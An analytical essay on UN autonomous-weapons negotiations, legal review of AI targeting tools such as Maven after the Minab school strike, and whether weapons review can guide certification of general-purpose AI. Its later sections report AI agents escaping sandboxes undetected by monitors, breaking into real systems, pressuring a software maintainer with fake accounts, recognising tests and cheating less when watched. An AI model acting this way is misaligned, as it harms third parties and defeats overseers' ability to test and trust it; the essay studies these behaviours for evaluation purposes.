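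The ban does not specify who has to anticipate the weapon's effects. An engineer with the full test results may be able to foresee an effect that the crew cannot. The December recommendation on human control is clearer because it refers to "those responsible for their use". Together, the two clauses amount to most of a predictability requirement for commanders, though neither uses the word "predictability". Neither clause gives a level of confidence or an error rate, so a reviewer would still have to choose one.

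### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated a new draft that kept the disputed terms. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He had added an explanation of what they meant in this context because they were very important to many other delegations. Because it is hard to ensure that people understand a weapon, the new draft also recommended ensuring that it "can be understood", a change that attracted less attention. The new wording is easier to satisfy, since an engineer's understanding may be enough.

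The first reactions to the draft were encouraging. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Belgium said the group could not dilute it any further. Russia considered it a step in the right direction. The United States said the draft addressed two of Switzerland's three tests well and described the remaining legal work as a technical exercise. A further United Nations transcript records another delegation's firm support for the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33 and for the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability.

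The next day, however, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts that states would reach any agreement. That afternoon the Chair proposed to "stop the clock" and continue in the evening. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

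According to the Washington Post, as relayed by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The diplomats removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, along with a reference to ethical considerations.

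The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions. Its account fits the public record fairly well. Both governments had objected to the clause on 2 September, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. But China had also asked to delete three of the four terms, and India and Israel had problems with two. The United States and Russia may have forced the deletion, but other states also wanted a weaker clause.

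Supporters of the terms accepted a report without them because they wanted a basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch likewise called the text "significantly watered down" but sufficient for launching negotiations. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). A year earlier, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on the rolling text was made on behalf of 39 parties.

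### What remains in the adopted report

The adopted report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the Chair's summary of it at a preparatory meeting a week later. The summary mentions prohibitions, a requirement of human control and judgment, and measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle. These measures rest on a requirement that the use of these weapons and their "anticipated effects" in various situations "can be understood". Earlier drafts had placed testing and training under the same requirement. On foresight, the final text is therefore close to the December version, with the weaker wording "can be understood".

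The fate of the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited is less clear. The ban was paragraph 32 in August, and on 3 September the delegation that praised paragraphs 31 to 33 still counted paragraph 32 among the prohibitions. On 4 September Turkey listed a paragraph 32 that used "must", but by then the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 38 to 37. The group had therefore removed or merged an earlier paragraph, so Turkey's paragraph 32 may have been a different one. Human Rights Watch does not list the ban among the deletions and says that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Chair quotes the ban's final wording, so their accounts do not show whether it kept the word "anticipated".

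The difference affects a national reviewer less than it would in a treaty, because the elements are not binding and the duties under Additional Protocol I have not changed. But a reviewer who asks a ministry for evidence of predictability can no longer cite an agreed UN text that uses the word.

### The November Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. At the preparatory meeting, Austria said the elements should now become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and that another mandate for discussion only would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

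The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, attributes this to Russian objections that remained unresolved after an all-night session. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

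The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the states that gave up the four terms in September to get treaty negotiations gained little in return. They can propose the terms again, because the GGE put its elements forward "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". However, the new mandate also requires consensus, so any state that objects to the terms can block them again.

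## General-purpose AI models in weapons and targeting

The US military was using a general-purpose AI model to help people choose targets while diplomats in Geneva debated weapons that select targets themselves. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

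Claude also writes computer programs, translates letters and drafts contracts. Such a model has no single normal use, so the reviewer has to start from the job the armed forces give it.

### Three roles for one model

Suppose an army connects a general-purpose model to armed drones. The model processes their video, picks out vehicles and orders strikes without anyone intervening. Article 36 clearly requires a review here, because the model is part of a weapon system. Buchan asks whether software is an "integral element" of the weapon, and cites the Dutch and Swiss position that anyone reviewing a missile system must consider its targeting sensor. Buchan treats Iron Dome as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain links identifying a target to engaging it, as it does with the model and the drones.

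A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes defines a weapon system more narrowly, limiting it to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A lawyer relying on this definition might examine the drone's warhead and ignore the model. The US directive on autonomous weapons mostly removes this problem because it requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon a service acquires.

The review would have to cover the model's written instructions as well as its software version. If an officer changes "attack military vehicles" to "attack vehicles supplying the enemy", the drones may start attacking civilian lorries, even though the software has not changed. The reviewer should approve the exact instructions and require new tests when anyone changes them.

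In a second arrangement, the model only proposes targets, and an officer decides whether to attack them. Buchan considers such software a means of warfare, and gives as examples Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. Buchan also cites a view that these systems are at least methods of warfare, in which case Article 36 would still apply.

The officer chooses only among the places on the target list, and may know little about them beyond what the software displays. This makes Buchan's reading persuasive, despite the possible objection that a list harms nobody until a person acts on it. The reading has less effect in the United States, where reviews do not extend to means of warfare.

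The third role, in which the model summarizes intelligence reports about a site, is the hardest to classify. Buchan accepts that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting, but excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. This test covers a model that writes summaries for target files but not one that summarizes training manuals.

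A post published by the ICRC (2022) argues for a wider duty to review "technologies of warfare", on the grounds that technologies other than weapons may affect what a military can do as much as its choice of weapons does. That is often true, but the wider duty would also cover software that plans fuel deliveries. Buchan's test fits the treaty better because it depends on whether the information contributes to an attack.

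A summary can do harm by leaving something out. Suppose 2% of target files contain a note that the building now has a protected use, such as a clinic, and the model omits 1% of these notes. Over 13,000 targets, it would omit two or three of the 260 notes. A tester could test for this by adding such notes to 300 files and checking every summary. Even if all 300 summaries included the note, the tester could conclude only that the omission rate is probably below 1%.

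An army can also move a model to a new role within hours. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks the enemy's. A 2016 British rule, which Buchan quotes, calls for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The British rule suits general-purpose models well because it applies when soldiers start using a report-summarising model to propose targets, even if the software stays the same.

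### How far the GGE's description reaches

The GGE's September report may have widened the range of software that needs review. In the October analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari compares the adopted description of a lethal autonomous weapon system with earlier drafts. The June draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that weapons and other components be "operating together".

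The words "capable of" in the description, if read literally, could also cover parts of a network merely because they can help select a target. Sari considers it unclear whether states intended to require review of these parts.

General-purpose models make the literal reading even broader. A model that a ministry bought to schedule lorry repairs may also be able to find lorries in drone video. If that capability were enough to require a weapons review, the ministry would have to review nearly every AI assistant in its offices.

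There is a good case for a narrower reading:

- On 31 August the Chair told delegations that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old. Sari doubts this, but it is evidence of what states thought they were accepting.
- The description requires the whole combination to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. A component that can help with one of these steps does not meet it alone.
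- The GGE's elements are not binding, and Article 36 has its own terms. A description of autonomous weapons does not change what counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

The narrower reading would also let states' few reviewers spend their time on software that affects attacks. It would still treat target-proposing software as a means of warfare that needs review. Its weakness is that someone could connect an unreviewed model to a weapons network at short notice. A ministry could prevent this by barring any model from sending output to a target file or a weapon until a reviewer has approved the connection.

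### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted Anthropic to remove its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said its contracts had never included either use.

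In its statement, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But it said frontier AI models, the most advanced kind, were "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and engage targets without people.

This was a judgment about how a weapon would behave in war, and a company made it outside any legal review. The company's statement rules out using a model to pick out either warships on an open sea or fighters in a town, but a model might be good enough for the first use and far too unreliable for the second. A reviewer would need an error rate, test results and operating conditions to judge each use, and the company gave none of these.

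The claim still deserves some weight. The maker of a model has usually seen more of its failures than any buyer has, and sellers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do. But Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its reputation, so a reviewer should ask for the data behind the warning. The company said the department had not accepted its offer to work together on research to improve reliability. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI had excluded generative models until test methods for them matured, so there was no settled procedure for checking who was right.

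The department instead pressured Anthropic. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports that the department had begun the process of designating the company a "supply chain risk", which would forbid the department's contractors from using Anthropic's software. The department had already asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to document how much they relied on Claude. In a reply to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Anthropic called the designation unprecedented for an American company and said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

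*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June 2026 presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval. A company can still refuse a contract, but it has less power to enforce its limits on use once the military is using the model. This makes the government's own tests and legal reviews more important.

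Anthropic's limits excluded weapons that attack without a person's decision. They did not exclude software that proposes targets to people, and the military reportedly used Claude this way in Iran.

### Maven and the war in Iran

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners doing hours or days of work in minutes by clicking and dragging in a single program.

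According to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The figures come from a 2024 report, so they may not describe the version that forces used in 2026. They also cover only object recognition, and recognising a building does not show what people use it for.

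On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards navy buildings and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, years before the strike.

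The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong. According to Just Security, experts found that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The U.S. government had still not accepted responsibility in September.

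A UN fact-finding mission went further that month, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. This is a formal finding, but "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission asked American officials for information and received no reply.

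Why the strike happened is much less certain, because the available accounts rely mainly on unnamed officials. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but in late October the Pentagon had still not published them.

The officials agree that the target data were out of date. According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officers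 ignored for the sake of "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

AI's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, and Just Security reported that officials thought an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were listing overreliance on AI among several preventable failures, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

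These accounts could all be true. Maven could have proposed the site because the database listed it as a naval facility, and officers could have approved it because they trusted the proposal. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. No public evidence shows that Claude contributed to this strike. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, the model had played.

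### Whether a review could have caught the faults

A legal review of the Tomahawk would not have helped because, if the reported account is right, the missiles went where their operators sent them. Testing how accurately Maven recognises objects would probably not have helped either, since software can correctly identify a building from a seven-year-old image and still propose a school as a target.

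A broader review would have examined where the software's information came from and what officers did with its proposals. The table lists the reported faults, which the Pentagon has not confirmed, and checks that could have revealed them.

| Reported fault | Where it arose | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Old imagery and target data | Database | List the date of the latest evidence for every proposed target |
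| Analyst's note never reached commanders | Link between tools | Enter test notes in each intelligence tool and see which reach the target file |
| Officers ignored alerts | Users and screen design | Run exercises at wartime pace and count the alerts they dismiss |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Users and training | Insert wrong proposals and count how many officers approve |

The second check reveals the most and needs no advanced AI expertise, but a reviewer would run it only if the review covered the intelligence tools as well as Maven. This supports part of the broad reading that Sari describes, since a database that supplies targets matters more to civilians than many components attached to a weapon. To include such databases without reviewing every weather station, a reviewer can trace which sources the software uses and which ones officers expect it to use. Tracing the expected sources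 matters here because the tool with the analyst's note was missing from the chain.

Finding a fault also does not ensure that it is corrected. The Decoder reports that the US Government Accountability Office had criticised long-standing deficiencies in the target database system in 2020, and that the system's replacement was years behind schedule. The alerts CNN's sources described suggest that the platform's designers had also anticipated old intelligence. A reviewer with enough authority could have made approval conditional on a stricter design that prevented officers from approving a target until someone had re-verified its data. American legal reviewers generally cannot impose such conditions alone.

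Speed does not fully explain the missing checks. If comparing a target file with a recent satellite image took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. American doctrine includes an optional process, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

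Some targeting experts want more automation, such as software that compares target files with public maps and sends discrepancies to a person. Such software might well have flagged the school, but it would also add another alert that officers could dismiss. A reviewer would have to test it with the people who would receive the alerts. The Army should have learned the need for such testing from the Patriot accidents of 2003.

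In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36 calls for new rules that would stop AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, require traceability, and oblige states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. The first rule would be hard to enforce, because an officer who approves a proposal in seconds can still claim to have made the decision. Traceability is easier to check. For Minab, a usable record would show when the site entered the target list, which data supported its inclusion, whether Maven or a person proposed it, which alerts appeared, and how long the officer took to approve it.

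## Could weapons review serve as a model for certifying general-purpose AI?

An army that uses a general-purpose model for one targeting job can describe that job to a reviewer. When a company releases the same model to the public, its customers choose the jobs, so the company can't describe them to a reviewer. Certifying the model would require judging in advance how it will behave in all of those jobs.

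Buchan writes about AI in weapons, and the campaign group Article 36 and Harvard's clinic studied civilian regulation for lessons about weapons. None of them applies the methods of weapons review to civilian AI, so any judgement about which parts would transfer is inferred from how the two systems work.

### What current rules require of developers

According to Aspen Digital, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was organised around the intended purpose of each AI system, much as a weapons review starts from normal or expected use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators had to fit in technology with "multiple, shifting purposes", and they added separate rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Weil explains that a model falls under these rules only if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however much computing power went into it. The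 rules therefore apply specifically to models with no single normal use, which are also a problem for weapons reviewers.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. Models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations count as posing systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* compares the Act with American reporting rules from 2023 and calls the exact standards for identifying risk "inchoate" in both.

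Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Apollo Research (2026) highlights three of the code's requirements for evaluations. Companies must test with high scientific and technical rigour. They must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging. They must also include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for the limits of their assessments. Weapons testing has a close parallel to the safety margin, since a careful reviewer relies on the upper bound for a failure rate instead of the best estimate. The code requires the "state of the art" rather than a fixed general level of safety. The Future Society argues that this is best understood as a process that a wider community of experts keeps advancing.

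None of these duties requires a company to show that people can foresee what its model will do. A company could test rigorously, find that its model behaves erratically in ordinary tasks, and apparently still comply if the systemic risks were acceptable. The American proposal in Geneva also lacked such a requirement.

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly concern how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, and treats the model as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses its model against capability levels, and covers outside testing and deliberate underperformance.

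Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to addressing predictability. It argues claim by claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, is unlikely. One claim is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". This forecasts only the worst behaviour, so a user cannot learn from it how often the model will, for example, delete the wrong file.

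### Seven parts of a weapons review compared

| Part | In weapons review | For general-purpose AI now | Does weapons practice transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Would use break the law in some or all circumstances? | Are severe risks acceptably low? | With changes |
| Declared use | Normal or expected use | Almost any task | Fails for general release |
| Operating conditions | Targets, places, weather, duration | Few limits beyond the usage policy | With changes |
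| Evidence | Analysis, simulation, trials, combat records | Capability tests, simulated scenarios, monitoring | With changes |
| Pass mark | None in law; set for each weapon, if at all | Developers' own thresholds | Fails |
| Reviewer | The state that wants the weapon | The developer, with some outside testers | Fails |
| Trigger for re-review | Material change, new use or new evidence | New model or new evidence | Transfers |

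The phrase "in some or all circumstances" is worth copying because a certifier who had to apply it could not rely on good average performance and would have to look for the circumstances in which a model's use is unacceptable. Civilian AI has no single body of law like IHL to test against, so the certifier would first need a list of unacceptable outcomes. The certifier would also have to consider misuse, which a weapons review may leave out. Anthropic's CB-1 level exists because someone might deliberately ask a model for help with a weapon, and a certifier could not exclude such requests as outside normal use.

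Declared use does not transfer to the developer of a widely available model, because the developer does not control what people use it for. Companies further along the supply chain can still declare a use. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the companies that provide a model from those that fine-tune it, integrate it into a product or deploy it. A hospital that deploys a model to draft discharge letters, for example, can declare that use. Operating conditions transfer to the hospital's product for the same reason, and some of them are easier to enforce than a weapon's, since the hospital can deny the software access to prescriptions while an army cannot keep fog away from a missile's seeker.

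Weapons practice offers no pass mark to copy, but some AI developers use numerical thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of the company's own development, and its card for Opus 5.5 concludes that this has not happened. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR, an outside evaluator, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. That estimate is too close to two, and too uncertain, to settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed it.

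For biology, Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what score would have been high enough. Weapons reviewers should face the same question. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons in 2026. Its August report lists both changes, so outsiders can at least see them.

AI developers also judge their own products, so the two systems share a weakness in who does the reviewing. Outside testers help, but their access depends on the company, and a certifier that the company can exclude is a weak safeguard. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reportedly had no early access to the previous model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety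 testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

The rules for when to repeat a review transfer well. A new version of a model needs new tests for the same reason a retrained seeker does. New evidence can also justify a new assessment even when the software has not changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Weapons reviewers also repeat a review when a weapon is put to a new use, but this rule works only where someone has declared the original use.

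### A coding agent for one company

Suppose a payments company wants to use a coding agent, a model that reads and edits code and runs commands. The company keeps its programs and their history in 40 repositories. It declares four tasks for the agent: fixing bugs, writing tests, updating third-party components and improving documentation. The agent works on a copy of one repository at a time, without internet access, customer data or passwords to live systems, and an engineer approves every change.

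The reviewer now needs a claim that tests could disprove. One unacceptable outcome, which the system's logs can record, is that the agent changes something outside the repository it is working on. Forty repositories and four tasks make 160 combinations. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean runs of each combination would support a failure rate below 1% for each one separately, which requires 48,000 runs in total. If each run takes 20 minutes and the company runs 200 copies of the agent at once, testing takes 80 hours, whereas no army could fly a loitering munition that often.

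The company can also make good tests from its old bug reports by restoring the software to its state at the time and comparing the agent's repair with the one its engineers made. The 300 runs should use different bugs where possible, since repeating one bug 300 times would mostly test the agent on that bug. A small repository may not have enough bugs, and its row in the results should then show a weaker bound. Even with full data, each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as eight of the 160 bounds could be too low. The company should run more tests where an error would do the most harm.

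The conditions also need checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models online, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The payments company should therefore verify that its agent has no internet access by trying to make a connection from inside the agent's environment.

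A capable agent might also get past the barriers. AISI asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The figure excludes the 64% of all its runs in which the model refused. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the models were asked to escape, the results don't measure how often an agent would try to do so while fixing a bug, but they show that the payments company should test its sandbox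 as well as its agent.

The list also cannot include every text an attacker might write, such as instructions to the agent hidden in a component from an outside supplier. The company can pay specialists to try such attacks, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to their results. The list is complete only for conditions that the company controls or can recognise before a run starts. A weapons reviewer lists terrain and weather at the same level of detail.

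### The same agent for unrestricted use

Now suppose the developer wants a certificate for the same agent in the hands of anyone who pays for it.

| Condition | One company | Unrestricted use |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40, all listed | Any, including those not yet written |
| Tasks | Four | Whatever users ask for |
| Permissions | Fixed by the company | Chosen by each user |
| Connected tools | None outside the sandbox | Any, including tools users build later |
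| Checks on the output | An engineer approves each change | Possibly none |

A user can always create a condition that is not on the certifier's list by writing a new tool and connecting the agent to it. Testers of autonomous weapons face billions of combinations of known factors, but users of a general-purpose agent keep adding new factors after the tests have finished.

A single entry in a list of conditions can also cover an unlimited variety of situations. "Internet access: on", for example, covers every website and every person online. That entry would have applied to a security exercise in July 2026, when AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways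 that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Without a complete list, the developer could still draw a random sample from what its existing customers do, which would support a useful claim about the average. But customers give a more capable agent different work, so the sample describes how they used the previous product. The average also hides the worst conditions, as it did for the munition in snowy forest. If 30,000 sampled runs show no serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01%, but an agent that performs ten million runs a day could stay within that bound and still fail seriously 1,000 times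 a day.

An accurate certificate for an agent with unrestricted use would therefore have to be narrower than a weapons approval. It could cover what the developer tested, such as particular abilities and safeguards, but it could not approve the agent for use the way a reviewer approves a munition for use on open farmland in daylight.

### Predicting performance task by task

Some researchers are trying to avoid listing conditions. If they could measure what makes a task hard and what a model can do, they could predict the result for a task nobody has tried. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that for generative models, predicting indicators such as performance or safety makes more sense than predicting the full behaviour. It also points out that two systems can be equally good on average but differ in how easily people can predict them, as Seekers A and B do.

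Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They start from a weakness of ordinary benchmarks. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known set of mathematics problems, but one cannot tell from that score whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy.

Their method has three steps:

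1. **Rate the tasks.** A language model uses 18 written scales to rate what each task demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is.
2. **Measure the model.** Researchers run the model they want to assess on tasks with known ratings and find the level at which it starts to fail on each scale.
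3. **Predict.** A small program called an assessor learns from these results how demands relate to success, then estimates the model's chance of success on a new task.

In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would expect the model to fail because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. This explanation is better than a failure rate alone because it gives a reason, which a reviewer can use to write a restriction.

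The team rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and tested 15 language models. Its assessors predicted success on individual questions better than two kinds of program that don't use the scales, one based on numerical representations of the text and the other a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where a certifier needs it most. The study also found that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended. For example, a test can look harder only because each question contains ten sums. A model that gets each sum right 98% of the time will get all ten right only about 82% of the time.

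*Scales++*, a follow-up from October 2025, uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions. This could make certification cheaper, because not every test would have to be repeated for a new version.

The payments company could use this method to rate each incoming bug report, predict whether the agent will repair the bug, and send the likely failures to an engineer. Zhou and colleagues suggest similar rules for refusing tasks in advance. Such a restriction works like the order not to use Seeker B in fog, except that software checks the conditions for every task.

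However, the method covers only part of what certification requires. It predicts whether a model will answer correctly, but the payments company also needs to know whether the agent will leave its repository alone. The team's results come from benchmark questions, and the team leaves interactive real-world tests for later. They say regulators could extend the scales to tendencies that affect safety, but a tendency may be harder to measure than an ability, because a model can hold back from cheating when it is being watched but cannot solve a problem that is beyond it.

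### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It undermines the assumption that a system behaves the same way in use as in trials, an assumption that is safe enough for a missile seeker.

The best-known recent figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. This figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it concluded that it was being tested, and it does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

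To interpret this figure, a certifier also needs to know how often the model wonders about tests in its real jobs. If it did so in 96% of them too, the thought would not help it tell tests from real jobs, but if it did so in only 5%, the thought would be a good signal. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, and analysed whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment and whether they would sabotage safety research.

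Anthropic's own figure for the same model is closer to what a certifier needs. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model was judged to have treated the situation as a test and to have let this shape a real choice. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as such a case. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism seems right, because a certifier cannot correct a test result without knowing which way it is biased.

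*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post (peralice, 2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. A certifier who measured only the Fable 5.2 runs with the extra line would have estimated a cheating rate about a fifth of the rate without it. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

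Even many clean trials may then be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose the payments company's agent recognises 96% of tests and never leaves its repository in those, but leaves it in 3% of real runs and of tests it doesn't recognise. The 96% is deliberately pessimistic, since an agent can consider that it might be in a test without recognising that it is. The payments agent's chance of failing any one test is 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12%, so it has about a 70% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure. An agent with the same 3% failure rate that could not recognise tests would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of doing so. If either agent passed all 300, the reviewer would calculate the same upper bound of 1% on its failure rate.

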